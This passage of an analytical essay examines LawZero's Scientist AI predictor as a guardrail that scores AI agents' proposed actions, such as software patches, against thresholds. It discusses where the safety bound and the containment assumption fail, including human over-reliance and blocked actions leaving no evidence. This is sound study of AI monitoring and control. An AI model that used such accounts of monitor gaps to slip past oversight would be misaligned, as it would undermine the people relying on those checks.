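The bound doesn't cover people's dependence on an honest predictor. LawZero expects dangerous predictors to be rare because the harms it has in mind require many coordinated mistakes, but people can come to depend on a predictor that makes no mistakes. Suppose the designers defined H as a government losing the ability to make decisions without the system. Most accurate predictors might cause that, so R_shell could be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The guardrail would also have trouble preventing this harm, since no single good answer makes a government dependent.

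LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of hidden goals, but people have more reason to stop checking a predictor as it becomes more accurate. The announcement also says the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

### When the estimate decides

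LawZero's main near-term use for the predictor is to check other AI systems' actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an AI agent proposes a patch for a software flaw. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The deployment layer compares these estimates with preset thresholds, then lets the agent proceed, asks for more checks or human approval, or blocks the patch.

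The containment assumption doesn't hold in this arrangement. The predictor only outputs probabilities, but if the estimated risk is low enough, the agent acts without any person reading the estimate. In the SCHUFA case, the EU court treated a credit score as a decision because banks nearly always refused loans when the score was low. Here, the software always follows the estimate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio calls the guardrail's accept-or-reject decision "an agentic choice", though one whose only goal is to avoid dangerous actions.

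The guardrail also affects its own future evidence. If it blocks a safe patch, the records won't show that the patch was safe, just as a bank's records don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Engineers can test some blocked patches on an isolated copy of the software, but they can't test every kind of action this way, such as an agent's message to a customer.

Bengio's next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while keeping people safe, and use those estimates to decide what to do. Karnofsky's tool displayed the best action and left a person to carry it out, but Bengio's agent would act itself, so its safety would have to come from honest estimates and well-chosen thresholds.

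### What LawZero has built

The formal paper reports no experiments. It gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said work on the system was under way and that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales. In September, Lu and Bengio still referred to Scientist AI's "design requirements".

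In the 80,000 Hours interview, before the formal paper came out, Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. He planned to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights, and to retrain existing advanced models with the new method and data. Retraining is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch.

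The first guardrail may therefore not meet the theorem's conditions. Bengio expects an early, "scrappy" system "where probably the math doesn't apply". He thinks companies should still add it to their existing monitors, to reduce the risk from today's agents and gain time to build something better.
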